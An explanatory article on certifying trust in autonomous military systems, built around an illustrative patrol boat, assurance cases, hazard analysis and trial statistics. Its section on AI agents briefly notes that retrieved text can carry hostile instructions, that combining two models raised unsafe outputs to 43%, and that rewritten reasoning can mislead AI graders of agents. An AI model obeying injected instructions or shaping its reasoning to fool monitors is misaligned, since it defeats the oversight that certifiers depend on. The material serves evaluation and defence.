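# Certifying Trust in Autonomous Military Systems

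## What it means to certify trust in a machine

Certifying trust in a military machine means formally deciding, based on evidence, that an armed force may depend on it for stated tasks under stated conditions. Certification is hardest for autonomous systems, which choose and carry out actions toward a goal without continuous human control. Unlike an ordinary vehicle or weapon, an autonomous system may have no operator at hand to notice a problem and respond, so whoever approves it has to know in advance how it will behave, including when its sensors give misleading data.

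Suppose a navy wants an uncrewed patrol boat to guard an anchorage with north and south entrances. The boat scans for approaching craft, selects which ones to inspect, and reports to a watch officer ashore. (All numbers given for the boat are illustrative.) The navy can buy the hull, radar and software more easily than it can find out whether the watch officer can safely stop watching the north entrance while the boat is there.

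### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

Trust is a person's willingness to depend on a system when its failure would cause harm. In *Certifiable Trust in Autonomous Systems*, Lyons, Clark and colleagues (2017) adopted a definition of trust as accepting vulnerability to another party whom one can hardly monitor. They noticed that this is awkward to reconcile with testing, which is meant to remove risk, because trusting means accepting some. A watch officer who checks every report from an autonomous boat against a second radar does not yet trust the boat much.

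A machine's trustworthiness consists of the properties that justify depending on it, regardless of how anyone feels about it. Tate (2021) sets three conditions for trustworthiness in *Trust, Trustworthiness, and Assurance of AI and Autonomy*, a paper for the Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit that does research for the US government. First, the system dependably does its job well when used correctly. Second, it dependably avoids doing undesirable things when used correctly. Third, the people who are meant to work with it dependably use it correctly. The third condition is easy to overlook. Tate gives the example of a car that drives itself for hours and then needs sudden, decisive action from a bored human. Even if every component works as designed, the car is not trustworthy, because people are bad at taking over in that situation.

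Reliance is what people do with the system, whether they accept its output, check it, override it or switch it off. Trust influences reliance but does not determine it, since an officer with no spare crew may rely on an autonomous boat that nobody ashore trusts. A system may be trustworthy or not, and people may rely on it or not, which gives four cases.

| | People rely on the boat | People do not rely on the boat |
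|---|---|---|
| The boat is trustworthy for the task | Justified reliance: the boat holds the north entrance and the crew watches the south | Under-reliance (a failure): the crew duplicates the boat's work and leaves the south entrance thinly watched |
| The boat is not trustworthy for the task | Over-reliance (a failure): the boat misses an intruder and nobody else is looking | Justified refusal: the boat stays in harbour and the crew watches both entrances |

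The table applies to one task under one set of conditions. If the boat tracks small craft well in clear weather but loses them in heavy rain, an officer who relies on it in both is right to do so only in clear weather. The aim is therefore calibrated reliance, which means relying on the system only as much as its performance in the case at hand justifies. A general campaign to increase crews' trust in their machines would reduce some under-reliance but also lead some crews to over-rely on them.

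The officer knows whether the crew is relying on the boat, but it is much harder to tell whether the boat is trustworthy. Tate compares this problem to the early days of civil engineering, when it was often easier to build a bridge than to know how much weight it could carry. He calls a system "assured" when the relevant authorities have enough justified confidence in its trustworthiness to authorise its use in specified contexts. How much confidence is enough depends on what could go wrong and how valuable the system would be if it worked.

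What it means to certify trust also depends on who has to trust the machine. Tate objects to speaking of "building in" trust as though it were a component, because different people need different things. A commander needs assurance. An operator needs to rely on the machine appropriately, which takes training and a good interface as well as test results. The public needs to believe that the system serves national security within acceptable ethical limits. *Trusting technology to wage war* (2024), a study of military robotics and AI, adds allies, who need confidence in one another's developments. Evidence that persuades one audience can be useless to another. Tate recalls that when American Airlines brought the Boeing 737 Max back into service, it publicised that the captain's wife and the first officer's mother were on the first flight, which may have reassured passengers but gave a regulator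 no information about the aircraft.

### Autonomy, AI and the place of the human

The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) distinguishes autonomy from artificial intelligence, though people often use the terms interchangeably. In the guidebook, autonomy means that people have delegated a task to a machine, and AI is one way of carrying out the task. The guidebook's example is a driverless ground vehicle. Its camera software might use machine learning, in which a program learns patterns from data, while its route planner follows rules that engineers wrote by hand. A vehicle could also be autonomous without any machine learning.

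An engineer can measure how often the patrol boat's image classifier mistakes a buoy for a dinghy without putting the classifier in a boat. That measurement does not show whether the boat, with its particular engine, radar and orders, will reach an intruder in time. The department therefore wants AI components tested separately and then again inside the complete system, on a realistic mission.

The department sorts the human's role into three levels:

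- With a human in the loop, the system recommends and a person approves or rejects. The boat proposes to inspect a dinghy and waits for the watch officer's answer.
- With a human on the loop, the system acts and a person supervises, stepping in when something looks wrong. The boat sets off toward the dinghy and the officer can recall it.
- With a human out of the loop, the system acts with no oversight. The boat has lost its radio link and carries on patrolling.

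One machine may switch among all three in a single night, so the department also asks testers to examine the transitions and cases where the design expects a human to intervene but no one does.

Under US policy, a weapon system is autonomous if, once switched on, it can choose and attack targets without further input from an operator. The definition expressly includes weapons that an operator can override. If the navy armed the patrol boat and let it choose its own targets, the boat would therefore be an autonomous weapon system even with an officer watching the screen, and it would be subject to a separate senior review process.

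### Testing, evaluating and certifying

Test and evaluation means gathering evidence about a system's behaviour and judging it against stated criteria. Engineers divide the work into verification, which checks the system against its specification, and validation, which checks whether it meets the user's need in the most realistic setting available. If the specification requires the boat to detect a five-metre craft at two kilometres, trials with a craft of that size can verify that it does. But if intruders arrive on jet skis, the boat may pass verification and fail validation.

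Certification is a decision by an accountable authority to formally permit the use of a system for stated tasks under stated conditions. Test results inform that decision, but someone still has to judge how much remaining risk is acceptable. The evidence has to cover competence as well as safety, because a patrol boat that never leaves its mooring is safe but cannot do its job. The Defense Innovation Marketplace's *Test & Evaluation, Validation & Verification*, a Pentagon web page, makes the need for both explicit for uncrewed aircraft.

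### Where "certifiable trust" came from

The phrase entered American military planning through the US Air Force's *Technology Horizons* (2010), a nine-month study of where the service should put its research money over the following decade. Werner Dahm, then the Air Force's chief scientist, led the study, and its conclusions were his own, not official policy. He wanted far more autonomy, partly to cut personnel costs and partly to act faster than opponents who depend on human planning. He concluded that engineers could already build highly autonomous systems but could not get them certified, because verification and validation methods were not good enough.

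Dahm's argument starts from the number of situations that an adaptive machine can meet. If the patrol boat's surroundings are described by 20 features, such as sea state, visibility and the bearing of the nearest vessel, and each feature can take 10 values, there are 10^20 combinations. A simulator that ran a million of them every second would need about three million years to finish. Tests can therefore sample only a tiny fraction of them, and if certification requires confidence about all of them, only fairly simple autonomy can pass. Dahm also worried that an adversary who does not insist on certification could field machines with greater autonomy sooner. He thought that developing the missing certification methods might take a decade or more.

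This was an unusual top priority for a chief scientist. FlightGlobal, an aviation news outlet, remarked that Dahm had ranked an obscure branch of software research above directed energy and satellite-killing weapons. Dahm told Air & Space Forces Magazine that he would spend extra research funds on it first.

Air forces certify conventional fighters without testing every state of their software, so the claim about numbers, though correct, doesn't rule out certifying autonomous systems. The Defense Innovation Marketplace page repeats Dahm's finding but questions the remedy. It suggests that proving how a system will behave across a near-infinite range of states may be unnecessary, since the worst problems are likely to come from hidden assumptions in the approach rather than gaps in stated coverage. The Air Force's own laboratory took a middle course. *Trust and Certification of Autonomous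 Systems* describes replacing exhaustive tests with mathematical proofs where possible and placing bounds on the failures that neither tests nor proofs would catch.

The strategic worry also needs qualifying, because an uncertified machine can fail the force that fields it. In the Increment interview *Can an autonomous weapons system be trusted?*, the philosopher David Danks pointed out that in Western militaries the person who deploys a weapon answers for its failures, which gives them good reason not to use one they don't trust. An opponent gains from skipping certification only if its machines work well enough anyway, or if it minds the failures less.

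Seven years after Dahm's study, Lyons and colleagues tried to turn the phrase into a procedure. They proposed to verify a system's trustworthiness by making its goals, reasoning and limits visible to designers, testers and users. They would then validate it through scenario-based training, with people and machine working together through increasingly difficult exercises that include degraded communications and morally contentious situations. The proposal rightly treats the operator's understanding as something to test. But it confuses the crew's confidence, which is evidence about the crew, with the system's trustworthiness, and a certifier needs to assess the two separately. A crew can finish a month of exercises with great confidence in a boat whose worst weakness never came up.

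### Certifying an aircraft, qualifying a pilot

Air forces can certify machines that they cannot test exhaustively because they put a pilot in them. Lyons and colleagues observe that airworthiness certification relies heavily on the human pilot to deal with whatever the tests did not cover. *Certifying an Autonomous System to Complete Tasks Currently Reserved for Qualified Pilots* (Costello, 2020), a dissertation by a serving US naval officer, explains that when naval officials clear an aircraft for flight, they certify that a qualified pilot can use it to carry out the mission safely. They base this clearance on engineering: analysis, measurement and the reduction of known risks.

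The pilot's qualification works differently. To become a helicopter aircraft commander, a naval pilot goes through a syllabus and an oral board, and then a commanding officer decides whether to qualify them. Costello calls this "largely a trust process". The commanding officer is trusting the pilot's judgement in conditions nobody planned for.

This arrangement does not work for an autonomous aircraft, because its clearance can no longer assume a qualified pilot. Costello found that no method existed for certifying a machine to make the decisions that the Navy reserves for pilots. He then analysed flight tests of an autonomous helicopter system whose task was to land in confined, unprepared zones. The system could do this under controlled conditions, but not when it met conditions that its designers had not anticipated and that would call for a pilot's judgement. This was one system on one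 task, and later machines may well do better, but it failed in the area that the pilot's qualification is meant to cover and the aircraft's clearance leaves out.

Qualifying a machine the way one qualifies a pilot, by supervising it until a commander is satisfied, works only in part, because supervised hours are a weaker guide to how a machine will perform unsupervised. A commander who has watched a lieutenant handle thirty difficult landings can assume a great deal about the thirty-first, because the lieutenant has ordinary human perception and common sense, and fails in familiar ways. A machine that has made the same thirty landings might fail the next one because of an odd shadow. According to *Managing Trustworthiness in Advanced Autonomous Systems*, a conference paper on certification, observing an AI system's behaviour may reveal its capabilities but will not reveal its limitations.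 The machine does have some advantages over the pilot, since engineers can inspect its code and run copies of it through thousands of simulated landings overnight.

So an autonomous system needs engineering evidence for its hardware, software and hard limits, and a record of supervised performance for its decisions. The Department of Defense recommends a similar approach called task-based certification, which it likens to qualifying human operators. Evaluators assess the system on one mission task at a time and withhold certification for any task without enough evidence. They might certify the patrol boat to watch the north entrance by day but take another year to certify it for the south entrance, where ferries cross at night. The department acknowledges that realistic scenarios are expensive to build and that scoring a complex decision involves some subjective judgement.

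### Knowing what it will do, and knowing why

A commander trusts a lieutenant differently from the way a soldier trusts a rifle. Roff and Danks (2018) base an argument about weapons on this difference in *Trust but Verify*. One kind of trust depends only on predictability and reliability. The other depends on understanding the values, beliefs and dispositions of the trusted party. Someone who understands why another person acts as they do can expect sensible conduct from them in a situation that neither has seen before. Roff and Danks call the first kind thin trust and the second thick trust in slides titled *How to (Not) Trust an Autonomous Weapons System*.

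Roff and Danks argue that soldiers need only thin trust in their equipment. They need thick trust in one another, because battlefields change quickly and training cannot include every case. A weapon that makes its own plans undermines thin trust because it can behave in new ways even in familiar settings. It also undermines thick trust, because it has no human beliefs, desires or reasons, and soldiers are unlikely to know what it has in their place. Roff and Danks conclude, paradoxically, that more autonomy brings less trust, at least for near-future weapons and under current training and doctrine.

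Danks's interview suggests a modest sense in which thick trust can apply to a weapon. Someone who tells a robot to clear a room of hostile forces, he says, does not know in advance how it will move or what it will treat as hostile. To trust it somewhere new, they need to know what it prioritises and what actions are open to it. A sceptic will say that a weapon has no values to understand, and that talk of trusting it invites soldiers to imagine goodwill in software. But a person can learn a weapon's priorities and possible actions without supposing that it cares about anything. Testers could set the patrol boat's goals against each other, for instance by staging a vessel in distress while an unknown craft approaches the entrance, and record which goal the boat puts first.

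On this reading, thick trust means predicting a machine's conduct from its priorities, and part of it can be tested. But the machine has no counterpart to the moral side of trust between comrades, who can refuse an order and answer for obeying one. Software that has learned its behaviour from data also may not have priorities that people can state. Roff and Danks themselves warn that the human scheme of reasons and desires may not fit learning systems.

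They suggest three changes, which may all be needed together: giving each weapon a specialist handler, as military animals have; training the weapon with its whole unit; and creating a new development and acquisition process, so that everyone involved understands what the weapon is for. British policy has moved some way in this direction. *What does "trust" mean in relation to AI systems?*, a training card produced with the UK defence laboratory Dstl, describes rules from November 2024 that require suitably qualified staff, designs that operators can interpret, and assessment throughout a system's life.

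### Why trust is hard to establish

The Pentagon published its guidebook in September 2025 for people who plan and run tests of autonomous systems, mainly government teams. It is guidance, not a directive. It covers military systems that act physically on land, at sea, in the air or in space, but not decision aids that only advise. The department presents it as a snapshot of a fast-moving field and intends to revise it often.

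Its section on trust gives eight reasons why the question "How can we trust the system?" matters so much:

- The system may act at times when no human can intervene or fully oversee it.
- It has to work alongside operators, teammates and bystanders.
- Weather, terrain, lighting and electromagnetic interference vary enormously.
- Missions can involve many kinds of threat, friendly forces, and noncombatants whom the system must take into account.
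- Both the surroundings and the mission can change rapidly.
- The software may be a "black box", so that nobody can fully trace how its inputs lead to its outputs.
- Adversaries will try to disrupt and exploit it.
- It may have authority to use lethal force, or may otherwise endanger lives and property.

Most of these difficulties would also trouble the maker of a driverless taxi. The presence of an adversary most sets the military case apart, because an opponent can deliberately trigger failures that would otherwise be rare. Suppose the patrol boat loses track of a target in one approach out of ten thousand. In a harbour with only innocent traffic, the error might not matter for years, but an opponent who discovers which approach causes it will use that approach from the start.

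The department responds to the eight difficulties by having testers determine the conditions under which the system performs well, those under which it is ineffective, unsafe or vulnerable, and those under which nobody yet knows how it will perform.

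## Stating what the system is claimed to do, and where

A certifier needs claims that evidence could refute. One example is "By day, the boat detects at least 95 of every 100 small craft that approach the north entrance". A trial in which the boat missed 20 out of 100 would count heavily against that claim. Nobody can test "the watch officer can trust the boat", because no result at sea would contradict it.

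The patrol boat is eleven metres long, unarmed and capable of 30 knots. (All figures are illustrative.) It carries a radar, a daylight camera, a thermal camera and a loudspeaker. A machine-learning classifier labels objects in the camera images, and a planner that follows hand-written rules decides which craft to approach first. The software changes only when the navy installs an update. The boat reports by radio to the watch officer, who also commands a crewed launch inside the anchorage. The navy wants the boat to take over the north entrance because it is quiet, while ferries use the south entrance day and night.

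### Claims, evidence and argument

An assurance case is a structured set of claims, evidence, and arguments that connect the evidence to the claims. Its most established form is the safety case, which developed after disasters such as the Windscale reactor fire of 1957 and the Piper Alpha oil platform fire of 1988. Hawkins (2025), in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, traces the underlying structure to the philosopher Stephen Toulmin, who set out the parts of an uncertain argument in the 1950s. Applied to the patrol boat, they are:

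- Data: in daylight trials the boat detected 292 of 300 approaching craft.
- Claim: it will detect at least 95 in 100 on real daytime watches.
- Warrant, the reason the data bear on the claim: the trials resembled real watches.
- Backing, the support for the warrant: harbour records of traffic and weather.
- Qualifier, the strength of the claim: "at least 95 in 100", as opposed to "all".
- Rebuttal, an exception: the claim fails in fog.

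Hawkins uses an insulin pump as an example. The top claim is that the pump is "adequately safe for routine use", and the case defines each term. A design document identifies the pump, the user's guide and treatment guidelines define routine use, and "adequately safe" means that the makers have reduced every risk as far as is reasonably practicable. The case then divides the top claim into three narrower ones, about blood sugar falling too low, blood sugar rising too high, and infection. It keeps dividing claims until a piece of evidence can support each one directly.

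People tend to check the claims and the evidence but skip the argument that connects them. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, regard this as the main danger, because a case with clear claims and good data looks finished. They name four points on which to compare a test with real use, which are the article under test, the conditions, the sample and the measure. Each has to match the real watch closely enough, and the argument has to explain why it does. Suppose the boat's contractor supports the claim about detecting 95 in 100 by reporting that the classifier correctly labelled 990 of 1,000 photographs of small craft. The claim is clear and the figure is accurate, but the test differs from the watch on all four points. The contractor tested only the classifier, not the whole boat that the navy will field.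 The photographers stood on a pier in good light, whereas the boat's cameras roll with the sea. They photographed moored yachts from the side, but an intruder arrives bow-on. The contractor also counted correct labels, when the officer needs timely reports.

Hawkins recommends keeping arguments about the system's risks separate from arguments about the quality of the evidence, such as whether the testers were competent. When writers mix the two, their cases become long and rambling, and readers cannot find the reasoning about risks.

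### Writing the operating conditions

Operating conditions are the environments, tasks and threats for which someone makes a claim. Tate (2019), in *Assured Dependability for Autonomous Systems*, likens approval under such conditions to a driving licence. An authority may approve only certain pairings of human and machine, just as a licence to drive a car does not cover a heavy truck. A first draft for the boat's watch on the north entrance might read:

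- Environment: daylight, waves up to one metre, visibility of at least four kilometres.
- Task: detect, report and inspect craft of five metres or longer that arrive from seaward at up to 20 knots.
- Threat: intruders who try to slip past, and jamming of the radio link. The claim does not cover false navigation signals, hacking or ramming.
- Communications: a working radio link, with interruptions of up to two minutes.

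The threat line is the easiest to forget. Tate lists four kinds of attack on an autonomous system: denying it information, feeding it misleading inputs, taking control of it, and physically harming it. He adds that a complex environment can have much the same effects without hostile intent. For example, low sun may blind the boat's camera.

The claim needs a separate line on communications because a link can fail in different ways. The Department of Defense warns that opponents can disrupt, deny or deceive the data links that autonomous systems rely on. An officer who sees that a link is dead can send the launch, but has no reason to if the link delivers a false "all clear".

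The numbers should come from the mission. An intruder at 20 knots covers about ten metres a second, so from two kilometres out it reaches the entrance in a little over three minutes. If the boat's report takes a minute to reach the officer, just over two minutes remain for the launch, which needs two to get there. Detection at one kilometre, however reliable, would be too late because the intruder would reach the entrance before the launch could.

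Somebody also has to be able to check each condition during the watch. The officer can read wave height from a buoy and visibility from a harbour instrument. If the claim depended on "no unusual reflections on the water", nobody ashore would know when to stop relying on it.

Makers of automated cars already define an "operational design domain" of road types, weather and speeds, and test against it. Richard and colleagues think military users could borrow the approach, but expect it to be difficult because contested operations are harder to describe in advance than roads.

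### Requirements that are too broad, too narrow or untestable

Builders work from requirements, and testers check the system against them. The Department of Defense considers requirements manageable for hardware, power and communications, but often not for autonomous behaviour. Its example is a robot arm that must pick up a tool without hitting anything else. Engineers who specify every detail may write both "the arm shall not contact objects" and "the arm shall grasp the tool", which conflict because the tool is an object. If they list the objects to avoid, the list will omit something that later enters the workspace. If they instead remove every behaviour that looks untestable, the designer has only a general aim and doesn't know what the arm must decide.

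Requirements for the patrol boat could have the same faults. "The boat shall protect the anchorage" is too broad, because it sets no limit on the threats or the acceptable number of failures. "The boat shall report the 14 types of craft in the annex" is too narrow, because a boat that ignores a fifteenth type could still satisfy it. "The boat shall respond appropriately to suspicious craft" is untestable until someone defines "appropriately" and "suspicious", and two experienced officers may well disagree about what those words mean.

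The department advises requirement writers to say what the system must achieve and leave the method open, unless the method matters. It also advises them to set measurable goals, record their assumptions, state which decisions belong to the machine, and look for contradictions. The boat's draft conditions are contradictory because they allow radio interruptions of two minutes, while the arithmetic leaves only one minute for a report. The navy therefore has to cut the permitted interruption to, say, 30 seconds.

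Some omissions are harder to spot because experienced people no longer notice their own assumptions. Plans written for human crews leave out much that a human can infer. The department suggests drawing storyboards of the mission and going through them with operators. For example, a watch officer shown a storyboard of a summer afternoon might mention that sailing-club dinghies always cross the entrance at four o'clock, which an engineer would not have known to write down.

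The department concedes that people writing a system's requirements do not know the details of what it will encounter, and it asks them to leave room for changes and undocumented failures. This is hard to reconcile with the demand for precise, testable wording. One way to do both is to make each claim precise enough for the certifier to check, and to revise it openly, with new evidence, when the mission changes.

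### A small assurance case for the patrol boat

The top claim is that, under the stated conditions, the boat can keep watch on the north entrance without a second watcher ashore. Four sub-claims support it.

| Sub-claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| Detection: the boat detects at least 95 of 100 approaching craft while they are still two kilometres or more from the entrance | Sea trials with craft of several sizes, across the stated range of waves and light |
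| Reporting: the officer receives a report within one minute of detection | Timed messages over the harbour's own radio link, including interruptions of up to 30 seconds |
| Safe conduct: the boat stays at least 50 metres from craft that it is not inspecting | Thousands of simulated encounters, with enough at sea to check the simulator |
| Loss of link: after 30 seconds without contact, an alarm sounds ashore and the boat holds its position at the entrance | Deliberate link cuts at different points in a patrol |

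The argument is that no one else needs to watch the north entrance if the boat detects nearly every craft, the officer hears about them in time, the boat endangers nobody, and the officer learns quickly when the boat has gone silent. The number of trials each row requires is a statistical question to settle after this step.

The case has a gap because the navy sent in only one craft at a time in every detection trial. On a real watch, the boat may leave the entrance to inspect a dinghy, and a second craft may come in while the boat is behind a headland. The top claim could be false even if all four sub-claims are true as tested, because the argument depends on the boat being at the entrance.

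The navy could run new trials with two or more craft. It could narrow the claim so that someone ashore resumes the watch whenever the boat leaves to inspect, though the boat would then save less crew time. Or it could record the gap and let the approving authority decide whether to accept it.

### Finding hazards when nothing breaks

Engineers who examined the boat part by part could easily miss this gap, since the radar, planner and radio would all be working as designed. System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) is a method for finding such hazards. It treats safety as a problem of control: who or what gives commands, on what information, and with what effect. The Department of Defense describes four steps, which for the patrol boat would go like this:

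1. Define the losses to prevent and the hazardous states that lead to them. The loss is an intruder reaching an anchored ship, and the hazard is an unwatched entrance.
2. Draw the control structure. The officer commands the boat and the launch, the planner steers the boat, and reports flow back to the officer.
3. Identify unsafe control actions. A command can be unsafe because it is missing, because someone gives it when they should not, because it comes at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or because it lasts too long or too short a time. For "inspect that craft", the corresponding dangers are an intruder whom nobody examines, an entrance left open, a pursuit that starts too late, and a boat that follows a harmless yacht out to sea.
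4. Work out how each unsafe action could come about. Perhaps the planner ranks craft by how suspicious they look and has no rule about guarding the entrance. The officer's screen shows "inspecting", and the officer takes this to mean that the boat has the north covered.

No component has failed in that last scenario. The remedy is to add a constraint that the boat must not leave its post until the officer confirms that someone else is watching.

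The department cites a case study by Bowers and Thomas (2023) of an uncrewed aircraft controlled by a neural network. A team of experts applied STPA after the aircraft's mandatory airworthiness and safety reviews but before it flew. They found 50 more safety-critical issues, which led to 49 changes in the flight-test procedures. Some of the issues concerned the handover between human and machine, including a "safety" manoeuvre for returning control to the human that might itself have been unsafe. This is good evidence that the earlier reviews missed a lot, but weaker evidence for STPA over other methods, because a second group of experts might have found some of the same problems without it. The department also cautions that results vary with the skill of the analysts, and that STPA does not by itself estimate how likely or severe a hazard is.

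### When the system is an AI agent

The patrol boat is a fairly easy subject for an assurance case because its software stays the same between updates and engineers can list its sensors and commands. Richard and colleagues study a harder subject, the AI agent, which combines a general-purpose AI model with memory, access to other software, and a control loop that lets it pursue a goal over many steps. They focus on command and control, where agents might maintain a commander's picture of events or draft plans. The Pentagon launched a programme of this kind, Agent Network, in June 2026 and promised rigorous testing and oversight.

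Richard and colleagues screened 26 public documents, mainly American, British and NATO, and extracted 240 testing and evaluation practices. They counted a practice only if the document described what testers examine, at what stage and against what criterion. They then identified eight assumptions, in four groups, that the methods make about what is being tested, and compared these with seven properties of agents. They used a dozen interviews with specialists to help interpret the results.

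| Group | What testers assume | How agents weaken the assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Specifiability | They can sort behaviour into classes and test a sample of each | Agents devise new actions as they go, and two similar-looking actions can have very different consequences |
| Specifiability | They know in advance what inputs the system will receive | Agents choose their own sources, and text that they retrieve may contain hostile instructions |
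| Specifiability | The set of connected tools and platforms is fixed | Agents can gain tools and helper agents after approval |
| Stability | Repeated trials are independent samples of one stable process | Each step feeds the next, so small variations build up |
| Stability | Evidence stays valid until someone declares a change | Stored memories alter behaviour while the software version stays the same |
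| Stability | The objective is fixed | Agents reorder priorities, and a sensible adjustment can look identical to a misreading of orders |
| Composability | Tests of the parts are a guide to the whole | Agents pass one another free-form text, and plans that are valid separately may conflict |
| Supervisability | An operator understands the system and has time to intervene | Agents are opaque, change over time, and can act faster than one person can follow |

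Richard and colleagues illustrate the first row with a hypothetical agent that proposes two reassignments of military units. One moves a maintenance unit between support areas. The other removes the unit screening the main attack an hour before the attack begins. A tester who sorts actions by type would put both in the same class and might sample only the harmless one.

Richard and colleagues conclude that agents weaken all eight assumptions. They mostly infer this from how agents and test methods work, without trials of military systems, and they note that classified programmes may have closed some of the gaps. The inference is stronger for some assumptions than for others. An agent with lasting memory can plainly change without a new software version, but how much repeated runs differ has to be measured for each system. The conclusion about composability has some experimental support. They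 cite work by Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024), in which an attacker obtained unsafe outputs 43% of the time by combining two AI models, although each complied less than 3% of the time when attacked alone. The attacker chose that combination deliberately, so the figure does not apply to a command system, but the experiment does show that safe parts do not guarantee a safe whole.

The public record therefore does not support broad claims about an agent's behaviour. Richard and colleagues instead derive ten narrower claims, covering every group except supervisability, which requires studies of human operators.

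The specifiability claims are that the agent has a bounded role, that evaluators can recognise an unsafe plan even when the final answer looks acceptable, and that software checks high-consequence actions against explicit rules before they take effect. For stability, testers must be able to distinguish a real change in behaviour from ordinary variation, trace its cause, and deliver corrections to everything that depends on them in time for the mission. The remaining four claims concern groups of agents. Testers must re-establish confidence in the group as a whole, observe the messages inside it, trace failures to their origin, and detect abilities or goals that appear only when the agents work together.

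Most of these claims cannot yet be assessed with mature methods. Judging every step a system took to reach an answer, for example, requires records of what happened inside it. Tate asked for something similar for vehicles, so that after one hits a tree, testers can tell whether it failed to see the tree, failed to recognise it, did not know that trees are solid, planned badly, or hit the tree to avoid something worse. For agents, evaluators can have another AI model grade the record. But Richard and colleagues cite evidence that rewriting an agent's stated reasoning, without changing its actions, can raise the grader's false-positive rate by up to 90%. They consider these graders better suited to exploration than to certification.

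If the navy put an agent ashore to combine the boat's reports with shipping messages, it might defend the claim that "the agent drafts an hourly summary from four named sources and cannot send commands to the boat", but it could not yet defend "the agent manages harbour security".

### The objection from confirmation bias

Nancy Leveson, who co-wrote the STPA handbook, is the best-known critic of safety cases. She argues that people who set out to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is and overlook evidence that it isn't. The format seems to invite this confirmation bias, since the desired conclusion is at the top of the page before anyone has gathered results. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, reports that researchers have found it extremely difficult, perhaps impossible, to produce a case free of the bias. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins,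 who work on safety cases themselves, reject some other criticisms but accept this one as credible.

In September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan when leaking fuel met a hot pipe, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft's safety case had presented it as safe. Haddon-Cave (2017), who had led the official inquiry, *The Nimrod Review*, discussed the failure in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*. The military had outsourced the safety case to the aircraft's original manufacturers, and the people who flew and maintained the aircraft had no part in it. Forty per cent of the risks, including the fatal one, had not been properly closed or mitigated. Haddon-Cave found that military safety cases in general tended to be "self-fulfilling prophesies", and that auditors checked how they were written more than their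 substance.

He still calls safety cases invaluable when people use them properly. He wanted the services to write their own, with operators and maintainers playing a major role, and to rename them "risk cases" so that nobody would start by assuming the system was safe. The Nimrod case had faults beyond confirmation bias. It left so many risks open that a knowledgeable reader with the power to reject it might have done so.

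Independent review provides such a reader. *Assurance 2.0* (2020), a proposal for reforming the method, endorses competent outside reviewers but notes that they usually come in only occasionally, mostly near the end, when the design is largely settled and changes are expensive. It therefore asks developers to search for "defeaters", or reasons to doubt the case, at every step. It also describes a "countercase", a full assurance case for the opposite of the top claim. For the patrol boat, a second team would try to show that the officer cannot safely stop watching the north entrance.

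*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) distinguishes two kinds of defeater. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the claim is false, such as a log showing that the boat missed six craft in one clear afternoon. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt that the evidence supports the claim, such as the discovery that every trial used a single craft. Reviewers who look only for failures in the test data will miss undercutting defeaters, because the data may be flawless.

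Hawkins has developers look for serious challenges to the argument as they write it. After each layer, they list the challenges and answer each one by refuting it, changing the system or the argument, adding support for doubtful evidence, assigning a duty to the operators, or monitoring for problems in service. Independent reviewers then examine the result. In the insulin pump example, the developers find a report of allergic reactions to the materials in earlier pumps, a hazard missing from the official list. This simplified example demonstrates the procedure but does not show how many more hazards a real team would catch by following it.

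The search for defeaters is open to the same bias. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) warns that without a systematic process, reviewers' expectations and uneven expertise can make the search superficial. A contractor could list ten weak objections to the patrol boat, answer them all, and look thorough. *Defeater Cards* (2026) calls such entries "confidence-inflating" and proposes that authors record why they included each defeater, how serious it is, and why they dismissed it, if they did. An outside reviewer can then check the dismissals, where a biased author would most likely have gone wrong.

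Even with these measures, complete freedom from bias may be out of reach, as Hobbs points out. But a certifier who gave up assurance cases would still have to reason from the same trials to the same decision, with the same hopes. If the argument is written down, a watch officer who knows about the four o'clock dinghies can at least find the line that is wrong.

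## Deciding how much testing is enough

Each claim in the navy's assurance case needs a certain number of trials. How many depends on how rare a failure has to be and how sure the navy wants to be about it. (All figures for the patrol boat are again illustrative.)

### Counting trials without a failure

The boat fails a trial if a craft comes within two kilometres of the entrance before the boat detects it. Let p be the fraction of approaches on which this happens. If approaches are independent, the chance that the boat handles n of them in a row is (1 − p)^n. A boat that fails on 1% of approaches will get through 100 of them without a failure 37% of the time, so a clean record of 100 is weak evidence that the boat is better than that. At 299 approaches the chance drops just below 5%. If the navy runs 299 approaches and sees no failure, it can rule out a failure rate of 1% or more with 95%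 confidence. This means that a boat with a failure rate of 1% or more would pass the test less than one time in 20, not that there is a 95% chance the boat is good enough.

Setting (1 − p)^n to at most 0.05 and solving for n gives

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p),

which is close to 3/p when p is small. If the navy can stage 16 approaches a day, the cost rises like this:

| Failure rate to rule out | Approaches needed, with no failures | Days at sea |
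|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 4 |
| 1% | 299 | 19 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 188 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 1,873 (about five years) |

The 95% confidence level is a convention. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a study of self-driving cars for the research organisation RAND, notes that carmakers sometimes accept 50% confidence for vehicle components. At that level, 69 approaches without a failure would rule out a 1% failure rate, while 99% confidence would require 459.

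The navy can also allow some failures if it runs more trials. To rule out a 1% failure rate, it could accept one failure in 473 approaches, or two in 628. The same reasoning applies to the boat's earlier record of 292 detections in 300. A boat that missed 5 craft in 100 would do at least that well only 3.4% of the time, so the record supports the claim of at least 95 detections in 100, but only narrowly. A ninth miss would have raised the 3.4% to 6.5%.

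The navy has to set these numbers before the trials start. If it restarts the count after each failure without repairing anything, a boat with a 1% failure rate has a better than even chance of completing 299 trials in a row without a failure within 14 attempts.

A zero-failure test also often rejects good boats. A boat that fails once in 200 approaches has half the failure rate the navy allows, yet it has only a 22% chance of completing 299 approaches without a failure. A navy that expects its boat to be only somewhat better than the requirement should therefore pay for the longer test that allows a failure or two.

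### What counts as one trial

An approach counts toward the detection claim only if the navy uses the complete boat, with the software version it intends to field, under the stated operating conditions. Testers draw the approaching craft's size, speed, bearing and time of arrival at random from the range the claim covers, and the people running the boat do not know when the craft is coming. A satellite receiver on the craft logs its position so testers can work out how far away it was when the boat detected it. Testers also decide beforehand what will justify discarding a run, such as a fishing boat blocking the way, because otherwise they will be tempted to discard the runs that went badly.

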